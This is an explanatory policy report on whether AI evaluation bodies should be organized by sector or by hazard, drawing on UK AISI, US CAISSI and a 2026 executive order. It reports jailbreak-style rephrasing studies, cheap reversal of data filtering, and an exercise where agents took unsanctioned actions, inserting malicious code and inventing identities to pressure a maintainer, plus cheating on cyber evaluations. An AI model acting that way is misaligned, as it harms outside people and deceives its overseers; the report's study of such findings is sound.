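# Should AI Evaluation Bodies Be Organized by Economic Sector or by Hazard?

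## Two ways to divide the work of testing AI

Governments divide the work of checking artificial intelligence (AI) in two main ways. Sector-organized bodies each cover an industry or field of activity. A financial supervisor looks at how banks use AI, a medical regulator at how hospitals use it, and an equality agency at how employers use it to choose staff. Hazard-organized bodies each cover a source of harm, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, wherever it appears. They usually examine the model itself, the trained program at the core of an AI product. They might test whether a model could help a novice grow a pathogen, or whether it could copy itself out of its developer's computers.

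The choice between the two arrangements matters mainly because companies now build general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, into products in many sectors. (The most capable of these models at a given time are called frontier models.) A program that only reads X-rays falls to the medical regulator, but a single general-purpose model may draft a bank's letters, summarize a patient's notes and sort job applications. A fault or a dangerous capability in that model can appear in all three places, or in a place that has no regulator. This is a cross-cutting risk, and the two arrangements differ in how well evaluators can detect it and in who can then act on it.

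Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, give the basic argument for examining the model itself. A model gets its capabilities in training, every product built on it inherits them, and nobody can see them from any single application. By contrast, the British government's general position, which Clark (2025) gave in *AI Security Institute*, a written answer to Parliament, is that most AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use" and that the existing expert regulators are best placed to do it. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (2025), a comparison of the European Union, the United States, Britain and China, finds that sectoral oversight is specialized and adaptable but leaves gaps and is inconsistent.

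### Evaluators, regulators and standards bodies

An evaluation body produces evidence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluations as systematic assessments of a model's or system's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impacts, before or after release. The best-known evaluator is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. According to its founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), the Institute "is not a regulator" and does not declare any system safe or decide whether it is released.

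A regulator can compel firms to act, but only within its perimeter, which is the set of firms or activities the law allows it to supervise. There it can typically demand documents, order changes, impose fines or keep a product off the market. Outside the perimeter it can do little more than make requests. *Safety first?* (2024), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, contrasts AI safety institutes with medicines regulators. A drug company has to meet the regulator's standards of evidence before it may sell a drug, whereas the AI safety institutes of the time could neither block a release nor attach conditions to one.

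A standards body writes methods that cover how to run a test, what the terms mean, and what records to keep. Companies follow a standard by choice or because a customer or law requires it. Governments sometimes publish voluntary methods too. Singapore's testing toolkit, AI Verify, names specific technical attacks to try on a system, but Schwab and colleagues found nothing in Singapore's testing guidance that requires anyone to use it.

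One organization can hold more than one of these roles. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, can both evaluate a model and fine its developer, which is unusual. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China, and found that eleven have an evaluation body. Of these bodies, only the AI Office can act on what it finds. Schwab and colleagues also counted 136 provisions on evaluating general-purpose AI, of which six are in binding law and ninety provide for self-assessment.

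Comparing the two kinds of body is difficult because they also tend to differ in legal power. Most sector-organized bodies are old regulators with such powers, while most hazard-organized bodies are new evaluators without them. When a banking supervisor gets a change made and an AI institute does not, the cause may be their statutes rather than how they are organized. A legislature could give a hazard-organized body the power to stop a release.

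### Capability, hazard and risk

Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as the tasks a person or system can perform, and how well, in specific conditions. A hazard is any event or activity with the potential to cause harm. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) traces this definition to ISO/IEC Guide 51, on which many international product safety standards are based.

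A capability is different from a hazard, although people often use both words for the same division of work and speak interchangeably of a cyber team testing "cyber capabilities" and "cyber risks". Skill at finding software flaws is a capability. A hospital's technicians can use it to find and repair weak points, and a criminal gang can use it to break in and lock the patient records. The attack is the hazard, and its effect on patients is the harm. A model can therefore score high on the capability without any attack following.

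The confusion arises because evaluators cannot test an attack on a hospital directly, so they test the skills that such an attack would need. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, its cyber team identifies attack scenarios that could cause significant harm, defines the capabilities a model would need to make them possible, and builds tests for those capabilities. The team chooses what to look for by hazard, but it uses capability evaluations, which test what a model can do and are usually run on the model rather than on a product in use. Evaluators must then infer the hazard from the test score, and that inference can be wrong. A model may find flaws in a practice exercise and still be of little help against a defended network.

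### What each kind of body can know

Specialists in natural disasters have a way of splitting risk that fits this problem well. The United Nations office for disaster risk reduction, in UNISDR's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015* (2015), treats disaster risk as a function of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, carried the idea over to AI and wrote it as a product:

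Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

Hazard here means how severe and how prevalent the source of danger is. Exposure is how far people, property and systems are within its reach. Vulnerability is how badly it harms them once it reaches them. (Security researchers also call a flaw in a program a "vulnerability"; this report calls that a "software flaw".) Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate the factors with a chemical plant. Its owners can lower the risk of a leak by using less dangerous chemicals, which reduces the hazard, by building far from towns, which reduces exposure, or by giving workers protective clothing, which reduces vulnerability. They call the equation notional and say that the multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction", so it should not be used to calculate a numerical risk. It does show that a large hazard can pose little risk to a sector out of its reach, and that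 a moderate hazard can pose a serious risk to a sector that is both exposed and vulnerable.

In the example of a model that is good at finding software flaws, a hazard-organized team can measure that skill once, and the result is relevant wherever the model is used. This covers a good part of the first factor, prevalence, which also depends on who can get the model and whether its safeguards hold. The test doesn't measure how many hospitals run old scanners on an open network (exposure) or whether a ward can keep going on paper records for a day (vulnerability). A health regulator that inspects hospitals can find out both, but it is poorly placed to measure the model, which it may never have had access to.

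Later versions of the formula add a fourth term, which also depends largely on the sector. UNDRR's *Disaster risk* (2017), from the same UN office under its present name, includes "capacity", the means a community has to manage and withstand a disaster. Hendrycks and Mazeika offer an extended formula that divides the product of the other three terms by the ability to cope. For hospitals, this term would include backup systems and agreements to divert ambulances. The scheme also applies to harms other than physical damage. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) applies hazard, exposure and vulnerability to discrimination, and lists ethnicity, economic conditions and education among the attributes that can make people vulnerable.

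Researchers have already begun to rate the factors separately. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated how vulnerable each of 14 sectors is to each of 24 AI risks. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compared those ratings with 684 proposed and enacted US federal documents on AI. Finance and healthcare, which the experts rated as highly vulnerable, got less attention in the documents than public administration and national security. This is weak evidence that banks and hospitals lack oversight, because the collection typically leaves out general laws that do not mention AI, and those laws contain much of the regulation that banks and hospitals must follow. It is better evidence that a government can write a lot about AI without focusing on the sectors where experts expect the worst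 damage.

### The grid

Sectors and hazards together make a grid. The table below fills in a small corner of one, with invented examples.

| | Cyberattack | Biological weapons | Loss of control over an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | Criminals lock patient records | Wards fill after a deliberate outbreak | An agent changes prescriptions without approval |
| Banking | Payments stop | Little direct effect beyond absent staff | An agent moves client money against instructions |
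| Hiring | Thieves copy applicants' files | Little direct effect | An agent goes on rejecting candidates after a manager halts it |

A sector-organized body covers one row, and a hazard-organized body covers one column. Some cells are nearly empty, and some harms have no cell. For example, a hiring tool that marks down older applicants is a problem for the employment regulator, but it doesn't fit in any of these three columns.

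Suppose there are 10 models to check, 15 sectors with a regulator and 5 hazards worth testing for. If every sector regulator tests every model for every hazard, they run 10 × 15 × 5 = 750 tests in total. If five hazard teams each test every model once, they run 10 × 5 = 50. But a hazard team's finding changes nothing in a hospital until it reaches someone with authority over hospitals. Passing a finding to a body that can act on it is called a hand-over, and five teams serving 15 sectors need 5 × 15 = 75 hand-over routes.

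Under the sector arrangement, an eleventh model adds 75 tests and a sixteenth sector adds 50. Under the hazard arrangement, an eleventh model adds only five tests and a sixteenth sector adds only five routes. Tests must be repeated for every new model, but a route, once it works, can carry all later findings. Hazard testing therefore has the greatest advantage when developers release models quickly and the list of sectors stays the same, which is roughly the present situation.

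The example overstates the advantage of hazard testing in two ways. First, it counts the tests but not the work of interpreting their results. If 50 findings go to 15 regulators, somebody has to decide what each finding means for each regulator's firms, which makes 750 decisions. Interpreting a result takes less work than running a test, though a regulator with no AI specialists may be unable to do either.

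It also treats 700 of the 750 sector tests as duplicates, though many would not be. As the Ada Lovelace Institute argued, nobody can judge a system's safety "in a vacuum", because it depends partly on where and how people use the system. Small changes to a product can override the safety features of the underlying model, so a test of one version may reveal little about the version people use. If a chatbot suggests the wrong dose, a nurse with a pharmacist nearby may catch the error, but a patient alone at home may take the dose. Tests of the same model in these two settings would give different answers about its safety. How much the setting matters depends on the hazard. The safety of a model's advice depends heavily on who reads it, but its ability to design a pathogen hardly varies with the industry that buys it.

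The example also makes sector testing look somewhat better than it should, because it assumes that 15 regulators each have access to every model and enough staff to run 50 tests. For some hazards, they would also need secret information. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology argued in 2023 that only governments can run evaluations on national security matters, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. An agency that polices job advertisements is unlikely to have the knowledge to test whether a model can help with nerve agents, and few people would want it to have that knowledge.

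### Four questions for any arrangement

Counting tests cannot show which arrangement is better, because much depends on what happens after a test. Asking the same four questions about each arrangement makes real cases comparable.

1. Who detects the risk? Somebody has to run the test, or receive the complaint or incident report, that first brings it to light. This depends on access and technical skill, and on whether anyone had a reason to look.
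2. Who judges what it means in a given setting? A finding about a model has to become a statement about wards, trading floors or job applicants, which takes knowledge of exposure and vulnerability.
3. Who can compel a change, and from whom? A health regulator may be able to order a hospital to stop using a model and yet have no hold on the company that trained it. If the fault lies in the model, every hospital, bank and employer that uses it then has to work around it separately.
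4. What is missed? Some risks lie outside every regulator's perimeter or every hazard team's list, and others get lost in the hand-over.

The third and fourth questions are connected because choosing whom to compel leaves someone else out. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models the dealings between the makers of general-purpose models and the firms that adapt them for particular uses. It says that safety requirements on the makers alone risk giving a "free pass" to firms that put the models to highly risky uses, and that rules enforced one application at a time may never reach the largest firms, which have the most influence over the technology's direction.

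## The UK AI Security Institute, organized by hazard

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is organized almost entirely by hazard, with no team for banking, health or employment. The research agenda it published in May 2025 sets out six risk domains.

| Domain | Concern | Typical method |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | AI that helps people break into computer systems | Automated tasks of rising difficulty, then experts probing the model by hand |
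| Dual-use science (chemistry and biology) | Scientific skill that could also help someone make a weapon | Laboratory studies with novices |
| Criminal misuse | Help with fraud and other crimes | Large batches of criminal requests, with a second model grading the answers |
| Autonomous systems | AI that acts outside human control, for instance by copying itself | Tasks in simulated websites and networks |
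| Human influence | Manipulation, deception and emotional dependence | Experiments with human participants |
| Societal resilience | Harm from wide use, such as overreliance or unstable markets | Usage data, interviews and case studies |

AISI prioritizes risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced AI makes worse, and that a government research body is well placed to study. The agenda omits the details of the dual-use science work, and AISI considers its methods too sensitive to publish in full.

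Other teams serve all six domains. The safeguards team attacks the refusals and filters that developers put on their models. As AISI's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* explains, control researchers design restraints that should hold even if a model works against them, while alignment researchers try to make models act as people intend. A science of evaluations team checks the Institute's statistics. Another team tries to get the best performance out of each model so that test scores do not understate what it can do.

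### Money, access and the change of name

AISI reports funding of £66 million a year and a technical staff of more than 100. In October 2026 the government promised it an additional £120 million, partly to develop technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that AISI's American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million in 2026.

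AISI often tests models before their public release, but it has no right to do so. The big developers give it access under voluntary agreements, as Country News' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* notes. The agreements let AISI switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so that it sees the model's full ability, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). But The Star reported that AISI's researchers get no information about how the top models are trained. AISI needs no agreement to test open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter.

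The Institute changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" in February 2025. The government told Parliament that the new name reflected "the priorities that they have always focused on" (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2025). AISI's record largely supports this. Its first technical post, published in May 2024, already covered cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities.

The change did explicitly exclude some topics and add a criminal misuse team. The minister wrote that year, in UK Parliament's *Letter AI Security Institute*, that the Institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which other programs in the minister's department would handle. That team works with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, on subjects such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, according to Government Technology's *New vision set out for AI Security Institute*.

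### The test of Claude Mythos, from access to publication

Anthropic announced a frontier model, Claude Mythos Preview, on April 7, 2026. It withheld the model from general release because it feared that Mythos could find and exploit software flaws in networks around the world. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* recounts that Anthropic instead launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. The Star reported that AISI was the only government organization outside the United States to get access for safety testing.

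The cyber team had already been building steadily harder tasks since 2023, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds that the team used.

AISI began with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a practice system to retrieve a hidden "flag". It sorts these into four levels, from technical non-expert to expert. On the two harder levels, it averaged each model's results over five runs and allowed up to 50 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded on expert tasks 73% of the time.

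Capture-the-flag exercises test one skill at a time, but a real intrusion takes dozens of steps across many machines, so AISI uses simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts, which no earlier model had done, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, averaged 16 steps with the same number of attempts and the same limit of 100 million tokens.

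Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control systems. But it got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

From these scores, the team concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access. The team did not claim more, because the ranges had no active defenders and did not penalize a model for actions that would set off alarms. Evaluators rarely state the limits of their knowledge of a hazard this clearly. How many real networks are as weakly defended is a question about exposure and vulnerability.

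AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic's announcement. It gave every organization the same advice: install security updates, control who has access, keep full logs and consult the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency. Others, including the financial regulators, had to work out what the findings meant for a payment system or a hospital.

The results soon went out of date. By mid-May AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

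### Filtering viruses out of a biology model

AISI's biology work is less public, but a study from October 2026 illustrates it well. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), from AISI, the University of Oxford and elsewhere, tested a safeguard for models that learn from protein sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. Biologists use these models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers typically release them as open-weight models, so a filter on the developer's own servers would offer no protection. Some developers instead remove viral proteins from the training data, hoping the model never learns to work with them.

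The group trained models of one widely used design, ESM-2, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). At each size they trained one model on the full data and others on filtered data. The strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives. They compared the models on three prediction tasks, using both viral and non-viral proteins. Then, as an attacker might, they trained the filtered models further on the removed sequences to see how hard it would be to undo the safeguard.

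The filter made the largest model's predictions about mutations in viral proteins less accurate, lowering their rank correlation with laboratory measurements by 0.124 (1 is perfect agreement). Its predictions about non-viral proteins hardly changed. The filter worsened viral predictions more in larger models, which is encouraging for using the method on even bigger ones.

Filtering was also cheap to reverse. Even for the largest model, recovering the lost performance took at most about 20 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, and cost under $80. That figure leaves out the work of finding suitable sequences, but most of them are public. AISI researchers had earlier helped to test filtering in language models, in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026). It was far harder to undo there than safeguards added after training, yet Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing it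 would also cost less than $100.

There are reasons to be cautious about the protein results. Most of the lost performance was on one family, the retroviruses, while mutation predictions for the family that includes influenza barely changed. The group had the resources to train each model only once. They also say they measured "capability on viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm", because there is no accepted way to convert one into the other for this kind of model.

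They conclude that filtering may need to be combined with control over who can get the models or the data needed to retrain them. AISI can recommend such controls to ministers and developers but cannot impose them.

### What one team can see across many models

Sector regulators would have had little reason to run the protein study, since protein models aren't specific to banking, healthcare or employment. The larger advantage of AISI's structure is that the same team tests models from rival companies on the same tasks year after year, so it can measure how fast a hazard is growing.

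In November 2025 AISI estimated that cyber capability, measured by the length of the tasks that models can complete on their own, was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, as The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reported. Task length grows about 2.8 times in a year at the first rate and nearly six times at the second. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, though it was unclear in May whether their results reflected a new trend or a single jump.

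The same tasks also show how long a dangerous skill stays limited to a few companies. AISI found that for most of 2025, open-weight models matched the cyber performance of closed frontier models six to ten months after the closed models were released. By mid-2026, the gap had narrowed to four to seven months. A bank supervisor or hospital regulator could use that gap to estimate roughly how long it has before such a skill is available to anyone.

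These trends are only as reliable as the tests used to measure them, and AISI has reported two problems with the tests. Models do better when the tester lets them use more computing power, so a cap on tokens changes both the score and the apparent speed of progress. AISI also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A team that has watched many models attempt the same task can notice both problems more easily.

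### What AISI leaves out, and what it cannot order

No AISI team is responsible for checking whether a hiring tool marks down older applicants. In a 2025 letter, the minister pointed instead to the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for bias but does not police employers. In July 2026 the prime minister merged the department responsible for the challenge with the business department and moved its digital work elsewhere, according to Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives 'digital' back to DCMS* (2026).

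The institute partly covers errors in medical care. Its societal resilience team wants to model risks including harm to health from unreliable AI output, and its human influence team has planned to study whether people who take a chatbot's health advice end up better or worse off. Such research could reveal a problem across the population, but a hospital could not use it to establish whether a product it has just bought is safe on its wards. British policy leaves that judgment to the health sector's own regulator.

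AISI has no legal power, which limits what it can do about the faults it finds. The Star reported that its researchers have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested, and that they once took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. They pass such results to the company, which tries to fix the fault and reports back. This can work well while the company is willing to cooperate. If it declines, AISI can inform ministers and the security agencies, or publish its findings.

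Ministers have so far relied on persuasion too. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control, and said that the government would legislate where necessary, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). That month, Taylor's *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026) described the Institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grew. One difficulty is that AISI's access depends on developers' goodwill. A developer may be less willing to hand over an unreleased model, with its filters off, to a body that can forbid the release. A law could solve this by making access compulsory, but AISI would then be a regulator.

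### Can anyone read danger off a model?

Some critics reject the idea of testing a model for safety. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote the best-known version of this objection in a 2024 essay, *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*. They argue that harm depends on who uses a model and in what circumstances, so testing the model alone cannot settle whether it is safe.

Events since the Mythos test give the objection some support. Defenders have used the same kind of skill, and the Cabinet Office credits two pilots using frontier AI with helping to find and fix more than 1,000 potential software flaws in government systems. Skeptics also point out, as Epoch AI notes, that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet its launch led to no catastrophe. The lack of a catastrophe is weak evidence, because the developer's filters and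 the defenders' repairs may have held attackers back, and it covers only a few weeks.

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) tested the objection in *Beyond Benchmarks*. They chose 160 test cases in 16 categories from AIRBench, a collection of dangerous requests that a safe model should refuse. They made 20 versions of each, changing details such as wording, punctuation or capital letters but keeping the meaning, and gave them all to 11 language models. They used another model to grade the 35,200 answers. Most models' safety scores varied by at least 5% depending on the version, and one model's varied by as much as 20%. Changing a few characters could turn a refusal into advice on smuggling drugs.

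They conclude that regulators should stop relying on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and regulate by application domain instead. High-risk uses such as medical diagnosis would need human oversight and audits of the system's real output. Low-risk uses such as summarizing text would need only clear warnings to users.

The experiment is good evidence that a high refusal score does not prove a model safe. It is much weaker evidence against testing for danger, because an answer to even one wording out of 20 shows that a model can explain how to smuggle drugs. AISI's safeguards team relies on this when it sends a chatbot thousands of automated variations on a forbidden question until one gets through. Regulation by application also has trouble with criminals, who do not declare what they are using a model for. If someone asks a low-risk writing tool for help with a pathogen, the tool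 is still classified as low-risk.

The usual reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that some capabilities are dangerous in any setting. AISI has tried to support this reply by testing people and models together. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported that, in one set of studies, non-experts with access to AI were almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus from scratch than those with only the internet. AISI checked the capability in a real laboratory. This work answers part of the objection because it measures what a model adds to a person's abilities, not just what the model can recite. Releasing a virus would still take materials, equipment and intent as well as a workable protocol.

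The reply is strongest for biology. It is weaker for cyberattack, because the outcome depends on the target, as AISI concedes in its caveat about undefended networks. It fails for hiring, because whether a ranking of applicants discriminates depends on the applicants, the job and what the employer does with the scores.

An accident at AISI in July 2026 shows how hard it can be to separate a model from its setting. AISI ran a cyber exercise 122 times across seven models, with open internet access and the developers' cyber filters off. It later found that in ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's newer model, Mythos 5, took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found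 no evidence of resulting harm.

The setting clearly contributed, since in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task legitimately. But in other runs it had everything it needed and behaved the same way, and nobody had told it to deceive anyone. A test of cyber skill had thus revealed a problem of autonomy, which a regulator watching one industry would have been unlikely to find first. By late September AISI had run a new evaluation for this behavior on a competitor's model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which attempted such attacks in simulation more often than earlier OpenAI models.

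AISI cannot yet say how likely the behavior is outside a test. That depends partly on how many companies give their agents open internet access and a difficult goal, and on who monitors those agents. AISI has started to gather this kind of evidence by analyzing 177,000 tools that AI agents use, but regulators are often better placed to ask the companies they oversee.

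## The United States: security testing and proposals for a new regulator

The United States also has a hazard-organized evaluator, with a shorter list of hazards than AISI's and about an eighth of the budget. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Its latest name, from 2026, uses President Donald Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

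In June 2026 an executive order gave the most sensitive testing to other agencies. Members of Congress have since proposed a regulator with the power to block dangerous models.

### What CAISSI tests, and with whom

According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center leads "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security and focuses on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." The list is open-ended, but four of AISI's six domains (criminal misuse, autonomous systems, human influence and societal resilience) have no counterpart among its three examples. NIST does not define "demonstrable", but the term presumably best fits harms that a tester can show in an experiment, which would make loss of control a borderline case.

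The restriction to unclassified work is a real limit, because much of a government's advantage as an evaluator comes from its secret knowledge of weapons. To help with this, the Commerce Department set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce in November 2024, chaired by the center's predecessor. Its founding members came from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health, and included ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories, some of which design nuclear weapons. Through a group like this, a specialist in nerve agents can help write a test while continuing to work at their own laboratory.

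TRAINS connects a team that studies hazards with other people who study hazards. Its founding members included the National Institutes of Health, which funds and conducts research, but no banking supervisor, employment agency or medical regulator. NIST now lists similar partners for CAISI: the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies. A finding about a model therefore has clear routes to weapons experts but no obvious route to hospital regulators.

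CAISI also has duties that AISI does not. It assesses foreign AI systems for backdoors and foreign influence, tracks competition with other countries, and represents American interests against what NIST calls burdensome and unnecessary regulation by foreign governments. It is also industry's main government contact for testing. That role could make companies more willing to share their models, but it also gives the center a reason to avoid embarrassing them.

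Like AISI, the center tests unreleased models only with their developers' consent. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the agreements cover testing before and after release, as well as joint research. The Commerce Department removed details of the agreements from its website the same month without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

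The center has a little leverage through government spending. Under an agreement listed by NIST, it helps the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, evaluate AI when buying it for a platform called USAi. A buyer can reject a product without any regulatory power, but doing so protects only the buyer's staff and the people they serve.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026. Its full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes its view of AI as "both a strategic asset and an emerging attack vector." Besides telling agencies to strengthen their own computer defenses, the order sets up a procedure for new models:

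1. Three bodies build a classified benchmark of AI models' advanced cyber capabilities. They are the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects military networks, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian agencies and companies to defend themselves.
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting others, determines when a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
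3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building will count.
4. If so, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can use the model to find and fix weaknesses early.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, not the public release. If the partners then have exclusive access for a month, the public gets the model about 60 days after the government does. An earlier draft would have given agencies 90 days to test new models, but Trump postponed it in May, hours before the planned signing, as CyberScoop reported.

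The order does not mention CAISI, the government's main AI testing unit. The three lead agencies have to consult the commerce secretary, who acts through the director of NIST, so CAISI can contribute only through NIST, its parent agency. The change also moves testing from an organization that normally publishes its work to one that normally does not.

Every step that involves a developer is voluntary. The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorize any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for releasing models. That sentence restricts only the order. Agencies keep their powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one ten days later.

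On June 12, Anthropic received an export-control directive to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A US official confirmed that the directive came from the Commerce Department, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone in response. Fortune (2026) reported that the directive gave no details of the security concern, though officials had told the company they acted after learning of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic called the situation a misunderstanding and has since released newer versions of Fable to the public.

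The episode shows that the United States can already compel a frontier developer to withdraw a model within hours. But the law it used governs which goods and technologies may go to foreigners, not whether a model is safe for an American hospital, and it gave Anthropic no published standard to meet. A regulator that could order a specific repair would have a less drastic option than forcing a withdrawal.

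### A finance department in charge of everyone's software flaws

The order also told the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days, working with AI companies and the operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for software flaws, so that organizations scanning the same systems do not interfere with one another. It also finds flaws and confirms that they are real, decides which repairs are most urgent, and helps distribute them.

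The Treasury is a finance department, but this job covers power stations, water systems and hospitals as well as banks. The order does not explain the choice. One likely reason is that banks and the Treasury have long shared warnings about attacks. Another is the state of CISA, which would otherwise be the natural choice to lead because its remit covers all critical infrastructure. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. The agency has had no Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office.

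Finding and checking flaws is mostly the same work in every sector, but deciding which to repair first depends on the sector. Suppose the clearinghouse learns of two flaws in the same week, one in software that controls infusion pumps and one in software that banks use to settle payments, and has engineers for only one. The right choice depends on how many hospitals still connect those pumps to an open network and how long banks could settle payments by other means. Treasury officials can probably answer the second question, but they need the health department to answer the first, and the order does not list it among those they must consult.

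The clearinghouse also cannot make a hospital install a repair, because the collaboration is voluntary. Some operators would struggle to install one even if they wanted to, so a separate provision of the order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. This is one of the few parts of the order that deals with the vulnerability of particular sectors instead of the capability of a model.

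### What follows from testing one hazard

Under the order, only a model's cyber score determines whether it is covered. Cyberattack is a reasonable choice if a government is going to test for a single hazard. Nearly every sector depends on computers, so a finding about cyberattack is relevant to hospitals, banks and employers, whereas a finding about pathogens matters directly to far fewer regulators. The score may also be a rough proxy for danger in general. The most capable general-purpose models tend to be strong at many things, so those with high cyber scores will often be ones that a biology team would also want to examine.

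The proxy fails for specialized models. A protein model like those in AISI's filtering study cannot hack, so it would fall below any cyber threshold however well it modeled viruses. The proxy could also fail for a general-purpose model whose developer had held back its cyber skills. In both cases the 30-day period would never begin. CAISI could still ask to test the model for biological risks, but it would have to rely on its own agreements and unclassified methods.

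The order does not require a biology test, even for a covered model, but nothing in it forbids one, since the government gets access to the whole model. Whether CAISSI's biologists can use those 30 days depends on what the other agencies and the developer agree to.

A different complaint is that the order overlooks harms that already occur. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a policy paper from the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation, objects that the order leaves out lending, hiring and health care, although researchers have documented unequal treatment by algorithms in each. This is a fair description of the order but a weaker argument for adding those subjects to the NSA's benchmark, because the NSA has no special knowledge of job applicants, and existing laws already cover discrimination by lenders and employers.

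The foundation's best evidence, however, comes from NIST's tests of face recognition technology itself. When comparing one photograph with another, many programs wrongly matched African American and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. In searches of a whole database, African American women had the highest rate of false matches. These results were useful to both police and airports, though NIST did not have to visit either to get them. So an evaluator can sometimes find discrimination by testing a program centrally, without knowing the sector. This works for face recognition because a match is either right or wrong wherever it happens, but it is harder to judge whether a general-purpose model has ranked job applicants fairly.

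### The secret framework

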